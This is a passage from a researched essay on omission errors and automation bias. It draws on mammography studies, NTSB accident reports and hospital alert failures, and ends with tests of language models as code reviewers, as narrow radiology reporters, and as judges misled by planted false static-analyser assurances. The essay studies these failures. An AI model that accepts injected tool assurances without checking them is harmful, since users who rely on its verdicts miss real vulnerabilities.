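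Their lead was probably not all luck. Povyakalo and colleagues argue that this kind of distortion was not a significant problem, because readers' ability was only weakly related to how many cancers they found. Also, some cancers counted as difficult because readers happened to miss them the first time, so readers should have done better on them with the program, not worse. In the 2008 analysis, Alberdi and colleagues averaged ability over both readings to avoid the problem and still found signs of harm among the best 10–20% of readers.

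That harm, though, was on signs that the program had marked correctly, so a missing mark can't have caused it. The researchers suggest that marks may distract very good readers. Because so many marks are false, these readers may also have learned to be less suspicious of a borderline sign when the program marks it. The loss of 14.5 points could include mistakes of this kind, since the program had correctly marked four of the 15 difficult cancers. When Povyakalo and colleagues analysed correctly and incorrectly marked cancers separately, they found no significant average effect on either.

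The reanalysis is therefore reasonable evidence that the program's effect varied between readers, but weak evidence that good readers make more omission errors. The second claim has some support from aviation, where, according to Jovchevski and colleagues, Mosier's 1998 study found that experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

### Why distrust didn't protect readers

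Many of the readers had a low opinion of the program. Researchers who watched them for about a month, in the trial and in everyday screening, heard complaints that it marked obviously harmless features and missed obvious abnormalities. Alberdi and colleagues later wrote that the program could still affect readers who mistrusted it.

A reader can distrust a program's marks (low compliance, in Meyer's terms) and still trust their absence (high reliance). The program marked most healthy women's images, so a mark was weak evidence of cancer. A completely unmarked set of images was unusual and did indicate that cancer was less likely. The more freely a program marks harmless features, the more reassuring it is when it marks nothing.

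The observers also saw some readers use the marks to settle doubts as well as to guide where they looked. One said she was recalling a woman because of a mark, and would probably not have recalled her without it. Others took the absence of a mark as evidence against a recall.

In their 2005 paper, Alberdi and colleagues therefore thought it plausible that readers had noticed doubtful signs and then dismissed them when the program marked nothing. They also considered reduced attention possible, but had found no evidence of it in the trial or the follow-up. Such evidence would have been hard to find with their methods, because the observers relied on readers thinking aloud, and readers can't mention a part of the image they never examined, though they can voice a doubt about a shadow. Recording eye movements would be a better test, because it could show whether readers with the program spend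 less time on unmarked areas that contain cancer.

### What studies of newer AI can show

Newer AI often helps people find more lesions overall, but the total can rise even when they find fewer of the lesions that the AI misses. In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI* (2026), radiologists looked for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. The AI alone found 71.0% of these tumours. With its help, radiologists who were recording only suspicious tumours found more of them, without more false positives.

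The AI did not mark the other 29% of tumours, and the overall gain doesn't show how well the radiologists detected those. Suppose the AI reduced the radiologists' miss rate by ten percentage points on the tumours it marked. They would still find more tumours in total unless their miss rate on the unmarked ones rose by more than 24 points (10 × 71 ÷ 29).

The harm an AI could do by failing to flag a finding depends on how many of its misses people would have caught without it. *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* (2026) provides figures for a rough estimate. Radiologists' original reports missed 54 of 3,623 strokes on diffusion-weighted MRI scans. The AI alone found 96.0% of the strokes, so it missed about 145. It flagged 43 of the 54 that the radiologists missed, so both missed 11. The radiologists therefore caught about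 134 of the AI's 145 misses.

If radiologists heeded every correct flag, the AI would prevent 43 misses. But if the lack of a flag led them to miss 43 of the 134 strokes they had caught without the AI, this would cancel the benefit. The excess miss rate would then be about 30 points, close to the 29 points among the medical students. There is no sign that this happened, and in the reader study the AI increased sensitivity by 16.0% overall and by 20.9% in challenging cases.

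In mammography, relying on an AI to flag cancers may do less harm. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025) compares cancers that an AI missed with cancers that people missed. Readers who examined them afterwards gave the AI's misses an average suspicion score of 26%, compared with 34% for the human ones. Many of the AI's misses would probably have been difficult for people too, so when people using the AI miss such cancers, the lack of a mark can have caused only some of those misses. But the readers rated 36 of the 210 lesions that the AI had missed as very visible, and relying on the AI would do the most harm in these cases.

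A study of capsule endoscopy, in which the patient swallows a tiny camera, bears more directly on omission errors. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* (2026), readers missed 18 of 1,550 lesions with AI and 211 without it. When they used the AI, they recorded only lesions that it had flagged.

This could mean that readers relied completely on the AI, or that the AI left almost nothing for them to find. Even if the AI had flagged none of the 18 missed lesions, and readers would have caught every one without it, it would still have prevented far more misses than it caused. The reading procedure also matters. For example, if software shows a reader only the flagged frames, missing an unflagged lesion is not an omission error.

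There is also some evidence that people check an AI more critically than they check a colleague. British and many other screening services have two people read each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI replaced the first reader in some readings. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. The AI found as many cancers as the human first readers but gave more false alarms, so much of this difference could come from second readers rejecting false alarms rather than catching cancers the AI had missed. The study also compared the AI's opinion with a person's, whereas measuring an excess miss rate requires a comparison with readers who were given no opinion.

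*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured a different error: abandoning a correct estimate for a wrong one after incorrect advice. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but they made this switch about 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make the switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

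These are commission errors. The AI gave an estimate for every image, so the experts had no opportunity to make an omission error. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a study by Dratsch and colleagues that likewise found that wrong AI suggestions made radiologists of all experience levels less accurate at reading mammograms. The 7% can't substitute for an excess miss rate, because it counts only answers that changed after advice, and someone who never looks at an unmarked part of an image has no first answer to change.

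Skill may also affect the two errors differently. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Experts may be good at rejecting wrong suggestions but, like the stronger writers, their performance may still drop more than that of less skilled people when the AI fails to flag something.

There is little evidence on how a missing mark affects people reading medical images. The excess miss rates given here come from one program of the early 2000s and a small pool of British readers. They are based on 35 cancers that the program failed to mark correctly, 15 in the trial and 20 in the follow-up, and range from two to 25 percentage points depending on the comparison. Alberdi and colleagues cite other mammography research in which readers also did worse on cancers without marks, so the effect is probably real. Its size could be quite different with current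 AI, because both the programs' misses and readers' trust in the programs have changed.

### Cancers that everybody misses

Screening studies involve far more women than reader experiments, but they often can't count the cancers that both the radiologists and the AI missed. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists found 105 cancers and the AI added ten, for a total of 115. Any cancer that all three missed is not in that total, and may come to light only when the woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening.

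A randomised trial that follows women for long enough can count these later cancers in both groups. If there are fewer among women whose readers had AI, the AI has probably reduced misses overall. That result wouldn't show how the absence of a mark affected readers. To find out, researchers could run the same AI afterwards on the images from the group without it, identify the cancers it left, or would have left, unmarked in each group, and compare the share that readers missed. Random assignment would make the readers and the cancers comparable between groups, which the 2004 follow-up could not do.

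Such a comparison would need a very large trial. Suppose that six in every 1,000 women have cancer and the AI leaves a tenth of those cancers unmarked. For an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the miss rate from 50% to 70%, each group would need about 93 unmarked cancers, or about 155,000 women. If the true increase were closer to the five percentage points found for individual signs of cancer, the trial would have to be more than ten times larger.

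## Accidents and alerts that failed silently

Accident reports describe omission errors that hurt people, unlike studies in which a student missed a gauge or a reader missed a cancer in a set of old mammograms. The most detailed reports come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents and names a "probable cause" for each. Its reports usually explain what an aid should have signalled, why it didn't, and what else the operators could have noticed.

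### A take-off warning with no power

On 16 August 1987, Northwest Airlines Flight 255 took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted. These movable wing surfaces give a plane enough lift at low speed. The plane rolled from side to side, struck a light pole and crashed. The crash killed 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's account, *McDonnell Douglas DC-9*. The only survivor on board was a four-year-old child.

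The pilots should have confirmed the flap setting from a checklist while taxiing, but the NTSB records that neither read out the items. The last safeguard was an automatic voice warning, which did not sound because it had no electrical power. Investigators traced the loss of power to a circuit breaker but found nothing wrong with it.

The warning had apparently worked earlier that day. A pilot who rode in the cockpit on a previous flight reported hearing it announce "flaps, flaps" as the plane taxied in (Flight Safety Foundation, 1989). *Safety Pilot Landmark Accidents*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), explains that Northwest required crews to test the warning only when they first received an aircraft. The system had a failure light, but the NTSB (1988) noted that it was on the front of the unit and came on only for internal faults. A system without power therefore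 seemed the same to the pilots as a working one that had detected no problem.

The NTSB gave the crew's failure to use the checklist as the probable cause and the lack of power to the warning as a contributing factor. The accident fits the outcome definition of an omission error because the flaps were up, the warning was silent, and the pilots could have checked. It is unclear whether they were relying on the warning. In a later report, the NTSB wrote that they "apparently relied" on it and called this a "primary/backup inversion", Wiener and Curry's 1980 term for treating a backup as the main source of information. But the pilots were dead and could not be interviewed, and forgetting would explain the skipped checklist equally well, since a crew with no such warning might also have forgotten the flaps.

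Accident reports usually compare what happened with what would have happened if the alert had worked, not with how people perform without an aid. A working warning might well have saved Flight 255, but that doesn't show that having a warning system made its pilots less careful.

### Thirty-four hours off course

The evidence of reliance is much better for the *Royal Majesty*, a cruise ship that ran aground near Nantucket in June 1995 on its way from Bermuda to Boston. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, so the officers could testify. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes how, in calm seas and clear weather, the ship came to be 17 miles from where the officers thought it was.

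About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading and does not account for wind or current. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates, and the ship slowly drifted west.

The GPS receiver signaled the change with a one-second series of chirps and the small letters "SOL" and "DR" on its screen. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, where the officers probably couldn't hear it. It also had a connection for a louder external alarm, but the installer hadn't used it.

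The officers were used to a different alarm, on the autopilot, which sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the GPS was also using dead reckoning, both positions came from the same speed and compass readings. Both were wrong, but they agreed almost exactly, so the alarm could not sound.

The receiver also labelled its data invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer hadn't programmed it to read that label. The manufacturer expected a failed GPS to send either blank positions or the same position repeatedly.

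A third alarm should have warned of shallow water. The crew normally set it to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the keel, but during this voyage it was set to zero, the harbour setting. The NTSB estimated that, set to three metres, it might have sounded up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

The officers had plenty of other evidence. They plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they used the GPS's own figures, so this only checked the GPS against itself. A second receiver, the Loran-C, used radio stations on land and showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two positions at 5 pm and 6 pm that day and found them about a mile apart. If the ship had drifted at a steady rate, they would have been about 14 miles apart by 5 pm. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking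 the two receivers. The chief officer may have misremembered, like the pilots in Mosier's simulator who recalled cues that never appeared.

Some of the evidence seemed to confirm the GPS. The chief officer was expecting a buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and the radar showed an object when and where he expected it. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye.

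The second officer, who took over at 8 pm, had clearer warnings. He never saw the next buoy, but told the captain that he had. He later explained that the GPS showed the ship on track and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and finally blue and white water straight ahead. He acknowledged each report and did nothing. This looks like what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias, since he had the contrary evidence and still relied on the aid. The officers who copied positions from the GPS screen made a different mistake, since they looked at the screen but did not register the letters "DR".

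The NTSB's probable cause included the officers' overreliance on automation, the company's failure to train them, flaws in the equipment's design and the second officer's inaction. The board also noted that the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years, which may have persuaded the officers that they no longer needed a second source.

The case that the aid caused the error is unusually strong here. Without a GPS, the officers would have had to rely on something else, most obviously the Loran-C, which was correct.

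### A test car that waited a second

In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera:

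| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Keeps changing the classification and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, but holds back braking for one second and gives no alert | Still looking down |
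| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Sounding the alert | Starts to steer left |

The car was silent partly because its software couldn't work out where the woman was going. The software made no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it discarded an object's previous positions each time it reclassified the object. Uber had also added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

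The delay probably made little difference to the operator. She took about a second from looking up to turning the wheel, so an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have come too late for her to stop. The collision warning that Volvo had built into the car could have alerted her earlier, but Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the car's automatic braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

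The street was lit and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and react, but the operator's phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. The probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system. Contributing factors included Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its failure to guard against automation complacency.

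This was an omission error, but the missing alert didn't cause her to look away from the road, since she had been looking down on and off throughout the trip. The automated driving probably allowed her to do this. Earlier, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight, which hardly anyone could do while steering by hand. An experiment in which people drove the car themselves, with only a warning system, might therefore find far fewer errors.

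### A runway alert that never came

When an automated aid misses a hazard and a disaster follows, the people using it haven't always made an omission error. One example is the accident at New York's LaGuardia Airport on 22 March 2026, when an Air Canada Express jet collided with a fire truck while landing and both pilots died. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), the control tower had ASDE-X, a system that tracks planes and vehicles on the ground and warns controllers of possible collisions. Fortune (2026) reports that 35 airports have it.

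ASDE-X gave no warning. The truck was one of seven emergency vehicles waiting close together, none of which had a transponder to identify it. Their radar signals kept merging and separating, and the display showed two targets instead of seven. The system could not follow the truck's path, so it did not predict the collision.

The controller cleared the truck to cross the runway about two minutes after clearing the plane to land on it. This was clearly a mistake, and the controller knew about both movements without ASDE-X. Eight seconds after clearing the truck, the controller gave a short instruction to another plane and then immediately told the truck to stop, so the controller noticed the problem without an alert, but too late. The truck kept going and entered the runway about ten seconds later.

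Nothing in the report shows that the controller was relying on ASDE-X to catch such mistakes. The controller was giving instructions on two radio frequencies while a colleague coordinated the response to an emergency involving another plane. These competing demands on attention could explain the mistake even if the controller was not relying on the system.

ASDE-X did warn the truck's crew, although it failed for another group of operators. The red lights it controls at the runway entrance came on before the truck received its clearance and stayed on until about three seconds before the collision. By driving past them, the crew failed to respond to a correct alert.

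The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said more work was needed to establish whether an alert could have prevented the crash (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Even if an alert could have, investigators would still need to find out whether the controller would have acted differently in a tower without ASDE-X.

### Hospital alerts that stopped appearing

In a hospital, an alert can stop working without an accident or other event that would lead someone to investigate. Wright and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, described four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, two of which made alerts disappear. One alert reminded doctors to monitor thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. It stopped working when the drug's internal code changed in another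 system. The other alert, for lead screening in children, stopped after someone accidentally edited its rule.

The other two faults produced unnecessary alerts, including some that suggested aspirin or a similar drug for patients already taking one. Doctors can see and report such faults. Wright and colleagues found that missing alerts were particularly difficult to detect and that malfunctions often lasted a long time. A doctor who never sees a thyroid reminder has little reason to suspect that the software is broken, because the patient may not need the test.

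Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, who oversee such software in hospitals. Of the respondents, 93% had experienced at least one malfunction, and two-thirds had them at least once a year. The survey was preliminary, and people who had had trouble may have been more likely to respond. It counted software faults, including false alerts, not mistakes by doctors. Some doctors presumably kept ordering the thyroid test from their own knowledge after the alert disappeared.

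Unlike accidents, faults like these could still allow a rough comparison with unaided work, using data from real care. A hospital could compare the share of amiodarone patients who went without the test before it introduced the alert, while the alert worked, and after the alert failed. If doctors missed more tests after the failure than before the alert existed, reliance on the alert might explain the excess. The hospital would have to allow for other changes over those years, such as new doctors and new guidelines.

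### What accident files leave out

Accidents enter the record because the operators failed to prevent them. Suppose that crews forget to set the flaps on 1,000 flights where the take-off warning has failed. On 990 of them, a pilot notices in time, and the other ten planes crash. Investigators then have ten reports in which the warning was silent and the crew missed the evidence, and probably none about the 990 successes. Someone who read only the reports would think that crews always miss the error when the warning fails, but in this example they miss it 1% of the time.

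The ten reports also can't show how many of the crashes the aid caused, because they could look the same whether eight crews in every 1,000 would have crashed in planes with no warning system or none would have. The excess miss rate is 0.2 percentage points in the first case and one point in the second.

Larger collections of incidents don't solve this problem unless they include successes. In a 1995 paper quoted in the NTSB's *Royal Majesty* report, Rothblum and colleagues cite a study of 100 marine accidents. Inadequate knowledge of equipment contributed to 35% of them, and poor design for human use contributed to a third. These figures suggest that the ship's problems were common, but they don't include counts of silent alarms or of cases where an officer noticed what an alarm had missed.

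Uber's records come closer. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its test cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle hit the test car. This list is little help in measuring omission errors because it leaves out hazards that operators avoided. But operators could also record on a tablet when they took over from the car and whether the situation was critical. Researchers could compare such a log with the car's video to see how often operators caught a hazard that the system had missed. They would also have to search the video for hazards that caused no harm and that neither the operator nor the system noticed.

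Hindsight also makes the accident hard to judge. Anyone who knows where the *Royal Majesty* was can see that the red lights were on Nantucket, but the second officer believed that the ship was many miles away, where those lights are not normally visible. The NTSB allowed for this when it considered the fishermen who had seen a cruise ship in an unusual place and tried to contact it by radio almost two hours before the grounding. It thought it reasonable that the second officer did not respond, because the position they gave was about 17 miles from where he thought he was and they didn't sound urgent. It was less forgiving about the lights and the missing buoy, which it thought he should have checked because they didn't fit the ship's supposed position.

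Accident reports also aren't independent evidence for the theories of automation bias and complacency. The *Royal Majesty* report cites experiments by Parasuraman's group and research by Mosier and Skitka to explain the officers' behaviour. The Tempe report then lists the grounding as one of the settings where researchers and investigators have found evidence of complacency. The grounding does show that experienced officers can overlook a failed aid for more than a day, but the report's explanation for this came from laboratory research.

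### Whether "complacency" blames the wrong people

The NTSB states that it does not assign fault or blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages arising from an accident. Still, its choice of a probable cause matters to the people involved. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Poor Pilot Procedure Ruled Cause of Crash Fatal to 156*, after the NTSB named the missed checklist as the cause of the Flight 255 crash, the pilots' union complained that it had paid too little attention to the failed warning. The Flight Safety Foundation article, written from inside the NTSB, accepted that human error caused the crash but suggested that this explanation might not be enough to prevent another.

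The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) relayed a newspaper report that the plane's manufacturer had warned airlines in four letters between 1981 and 1983 that circuit breakers of this type were unreliable. The pilots may never have heard of this problem, and if they hadn't, they could hardly have been complacent about it.

Moray's objection, that the word "complacency" blames operators for design faults, applies even more clearly to the *Royal Majesty*, whose officers waited for an alarm that could not sound. The NTSB thought they probably didn't know this, but still judged it "inappropriate for them to rely solely on the alarm". *On Your Watch*, an article on automation in ship navigation, uses the grounding to argue for automated systems that work better with their crews. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* complains instead that the NTSB concentrated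 on automation and neglected basic seamanship.

Both complaints have some merit. Better equipment would probably have alerted the officers within an hour of leaving port. But checking a second receiver took little effort and could protect more than 1,500 people, so it was worth doing. Alarm design also can't explain why the second officer told his captain that he had seen a buoy when he hadn't.

The NTSB report on Tempe uses "automation complacency" freely and cites Moray and Inagaki's paper to support its definition, although they objected to this use of the word. The operator's conduct is hard to excuse, since she had a television show playing when her job was to watch the road. But Uber had made her failure more dangerous. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, and its supervisors rarely looked at the video that could have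 shown whether operators were using their phones. When testing resumed, Uber put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that warned drivers who looked away from the road for several seconds.

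## Tests in which a language model is the aid or relies on one

The take-off warning on Flight 255 checked for a few specific faults, so its silence meant either that it had found none or that it wasn't working. An omission by a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is harder to interpret. People can ask a model to check almost anything, and if its reply leaves out a problem, the model may have missed it, found it but treated it as unimportant, or taken the question to be about something else.

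Researchers have tested three arrangements: a model checks work for a person, a model with a narrow task leaves out a hazard it could have reported, or a model takes the operator's place and relies on another tool. Only the experiments on the first arrangement included people who could make an omission error.

### AI reviewers of code and text

Software companies usually have a second programmer review code changes before they go into use. Increasingly, an AI also reviews them and comments on possible defects.

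In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), which tests AI reviewers on code changes that each contain a known defect, the best systems caught about a third of the defects. The prescribing aid needed a sensitivity of about 41% to help the medical students overall, so an AI reviewer that catches only a third of defects could plausibly do harm, although programmers may miss errors at different rates from students.

The misses may also cluster in certain kinds of error. In a small experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), the language model Claude caught five well-known kinds of bug every time. But in all five reviews of a function that used the wrong interpolation method, it flagged something else and judged the function correct. Nothing in the code showed which method the field required. A programmer who knew the convention could have caught the bug alone, so relying on the AI would do the most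 harm with bugs like this.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), one Claude model accepted 28 incorrect code changes, but 16 of those reviews described the defect. In those 16 cases, the review would alert a programmer to the defect only if they read past the verdict.

The closest controlled experiment on people used an older model, GPT-4. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 flaws in 12 short programs, from duplicated code to logic errors, and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. Developers did a third of the reviews alone. They started another third from ChatGPT's comments, which they could keep, change or add to. They started the rest from comments that the researchers had written themselves but presented as AI output. These comments pointed out every planted flaw.

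ChatGPT pointed out 42% of the planted flaws on average. Developers who started from its comments missed a median of 50% of the flaws in their final reviews, and so did developers who worked alone.

Tufano and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's comments biased developers, who mostly looked at the code it had flagged and found few other planted flaws. The range of code reviewed supports this, since developers working alone commented on 484 different lines between them, compared with 371 for those who started from ChatGPT's reviews. But the same result could arise if ChatGPT mostly pointed out flaws that developers would have found anyway.

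A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there are 100 flaws, ChatGPT points out 42, and developers keep all of those comments. To reach 50, they must find eight of the other 58, a miss rate of 86% on the flaws that the AI left unflagged. Developers working alone also find 50 of the 100, but the published averages don't show which 50:

| If developers working alone find | Their miss rate on the 58 unflagged flaws | Excess miss rate with the AI |
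|---|---|---|
| half of the flagged flaws and half of the unflagged ones | 50% | 36 points |
| all 42 flagged flaws and eight unflagged ones | 86% | 0 points |

ChatGPT wrote one review for each program, and developers reviewed the same programs with and without that review. The researchers have published their data, so someone could work out the true figure by listing the planted flaws that ChatGPT left out and counting how often each group found them.

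Even the overall result is less certain than it looks from the two identical medians. Given the standard error in the researchers' regression, the AI could do anything from halve to double the odds that a developer finds a flaw.

When the comments pointed out every planted flaw, developers usually kept them all, so they were willing to follow correct alerts. They didn't save time, though, because they had to check each comment against the code.

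People who find few problems unaided lose little by assuming that whatever an AI doesn't flag is fine, as with the weaker writers and the spell-checker. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), language models caught many more planted bugs than human contractors did, so such contractors may lose less this way than experts would.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI drafts of messages to patients. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether the draft contained something false or left out something important. Here the AI wrote the text instead of checking it, so a physician who approved a false statement was following wrong output, which is closer to a commission error. The catch rates alone can't show how many errors the physicians would have made in messages they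 wrote themselves.

In the summer of 2026, Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Of those asked about their use of AI reviewers, 54% said the AI's comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient after relying on the AI. Yet 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% thought it had made them worse.

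Both opinions could be right, but a survey is a poor way to count omission errors. A developer doesn't know about a defect that they and the AI both missed unless somebody finds it later.

None of these studies gives an excess miss rate for the problems an AI reviewer leaves unflagged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) links overlooked, unflagged problems to automated systems in settings such as aviation, but specifies that those systems were not based on AI. For AI, it claims only that there is evidence of automation bias more generally, including in medical diagnosis. The evidence so far doesn't rule out that people miss more problems when an AI reviewer gives no alert.

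### Narrow questions and unreported hazards

A model can also leave out a hazard because of how someone words the request. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave language models 64 written descriptions of radiology findings. Each description combined a lung nodule with an immediately dangerous finding, such as a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air compresses the lung and heart. Each model received every description with each of three instructions: report all clinically significant findings, provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, or report only the nodule and mention nothing else.

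All four models in the main test reported the dangerous finding almost every time when given the open instruction. When told to work up the nodule, GPT-4o reported the dangerous finding 8% of the time, GPT-4o mini 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 53%. None of them reported it when told to report only the nodule.

The 8% and 9% are probably too low. Shin used two of the four models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge whether each reply mentioned the dangerous finding, but gave them only the first 1,500 characters. In a later run, the judges were given the full replies, and the rates for the two GPT models were about 20%, so these models still left out a life-threatening finding about four times out of five.

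Shin tested three newer and larger models on 24 of the descriptions, and their results varied widely. GPT-5 never reported the danger with either narrow instruction, although only nine of its comparisons for the nodule work-up were usable. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it at most 9% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 reported it 83% to 96% of the time. Opus 4.8 still reported it 96% of the time when the instruction warned that mentioning anything else would count as a failure.

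Images produced a similar effect. Shin pasted a yellow star onto chest images and asked models either to count the pairs of ribs or to describe everything they saw. GPT-4o mentioned the star in 96% of its descriptions but never when counting ribs.

Reply length also seems to matter. Replies to a single question about the nodule averaged 189 characters, compared with 1,770 for the open instruction, and almost none of the short replies mentioned the danger. With three questions, the replies were longer and Haiku mentioned the danger 88% of the time, but the GPT models still never did.

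One could object that a model told to report only the nodule is following its instructions. Shin replies that instructions also cause people to overlook things, and cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching a CT scan for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had added to it. The parallel is imperfect, since the radiologists hadn't been told to leave out other findings. The results for the nodule work-up are more worrying, because a doctor who asks for a detailed account of one finding hasn't told the model to omit others, such as a collapsed lung.

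Shin calls the effect the "inattentional gap" and measures it on descriptions where the model reports the danger when given the open instruction:

gap = share reported with the open instruction − share reported with the narrow instruction

The gap is a drop in the aid's sensitivity, not an excess miss rate. No people took part, so the effect on them is only inferred. Shin argues that a doctor who trusts the model may not notice what it left out. He cites an experiment in which physicians given inaccurate advice about chest X-rays did roughly 40% worse than those given accurate advice. But that experiment compared wrong advice with right advice, so it doesn't show whether people do worse with a report that omits a danger than with no report.

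A doctor who asked only about the nodule knows that the reply covers only the nodule, and may check the rest of the scan as usual. But the models completed the nodule work-up 91% of the time, and a doctor could easily mistake a competent, detailed report for a complete one.

A test on radiologists could give one group a narrow AI report on each scan, a second group an open AI report and a third no report. It would also need a fourth group that gets a report on the nodule from a colleague. People who have found one abnormality are more likely to miss a second, so any report that points out the nodule might make radiologists miss the pneumothorax, even if a person wrote it.

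Shin also added a second model that compared each narrow report with the original description and looked for critical omissions. It recovered the dangerous finding in all 24 cases and raised a false alert in three of 24 cases that contained no such danger. Using the open instruction from the start would be simpler, since that worked almost every time. Shin argues that practical systems have narrow tasks because of cost and certification, and that fully analyzing every scan would be too expensive. But the second model also makes an open-ended check of every case, so its cost is similar.

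### When the model relies on another tool

In the remaining arrangement, the language model might rely too much on an aid. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to decide whether a piece of C or C++ code contained a security vulnerability. The code came in pairs, a vulnerable version and one that programmers had fixed. The models also received notes from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. The notes listed risky operations, the safety checks that protected them and any concerns about missing checks.

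Some of the notes were false. For vulnerable code, the researchers replaced the real concern with an assurance that the missing check existed, often citing a particular line. For repaired code, they added a warning that the necessary check was missing. The models could refute either kind of note by reading the code.

DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerabilities with true notes and 64% with false assurances. Seven more models were later given the same test, and false assurances lowered the detection rates of four by 13 to 19 percentage points. By contrast, deepseek-chat did better with false alarms, correctly clearing 79% of the repaired code, compared with 67% with true notes. The alarms apparently led the model to look for the check that was reported missing, which it then found.

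Accuracy can hide this difference, because a model that calls almost everything vulnerable has little room to move. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far false notes shifted verdicts towards what the notes claimed, compared with true notes about the same operations:

asymmetry = rise in "safe" verdicts under false assurances − rise in "vulnerable" verdicts under false alarms

Across the seven further models, false assurances raised "safe" verdicts by 11 points on average, while false alarms lowered "vulnerable" verdicts by 6. The mean asymmetry was 16 points after rounding (95% confidence interval 10 to 24). The researchers had fixed this prediction and the analysis before they ran those models, but they made the plan public only afterwards.

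The models seem to have accepted the assurances without checking them. In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it to check each claim, it refuted the two kinds about equally often (79% and 76%). Alibaba's qwen-plus was an exception and disputed false assurances more often than false alarms.

Some of the difference may still arise because false assurances are harder to refute than false alarms. A model can refute a false alarm by finding a check that exists, but to refute a false assurance it has to establish that a check is absent. Deepseek-chat refuted every false alarm in 48 of 57 pairs of functions and every false assurance in 36. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, models that judged clinical notes also had trouble noticing what was missing.

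The 11-point drop for deepseek-chat is relative to its detection rate with true notes, which usually included a warning about the vulnerability, so it is not quite an excess miss rate. True notes about the relevant operations had raised the model's detection rate by about six points over no notes, although that gain could be chance and came from a somewhat different set of functions. The false assurances may therefore have lowered the detection rate by only about five points compared with having no tool.

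Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. The two most promising had these effects on the share of vulnerabilities found when the notes contained false assurances:

| Change | Model and code | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present each assurance as a claim to verify | deepseek-chat, original code | 64% | 82% |
| The same change | deepseek-chat, new code | 38% | 45% |
| Check each claim separately and show which ones the code contradicts | deepseek-chat, new code | 54% | 66% |
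| The same change | qwen-plus, new code | 78% | 84% |

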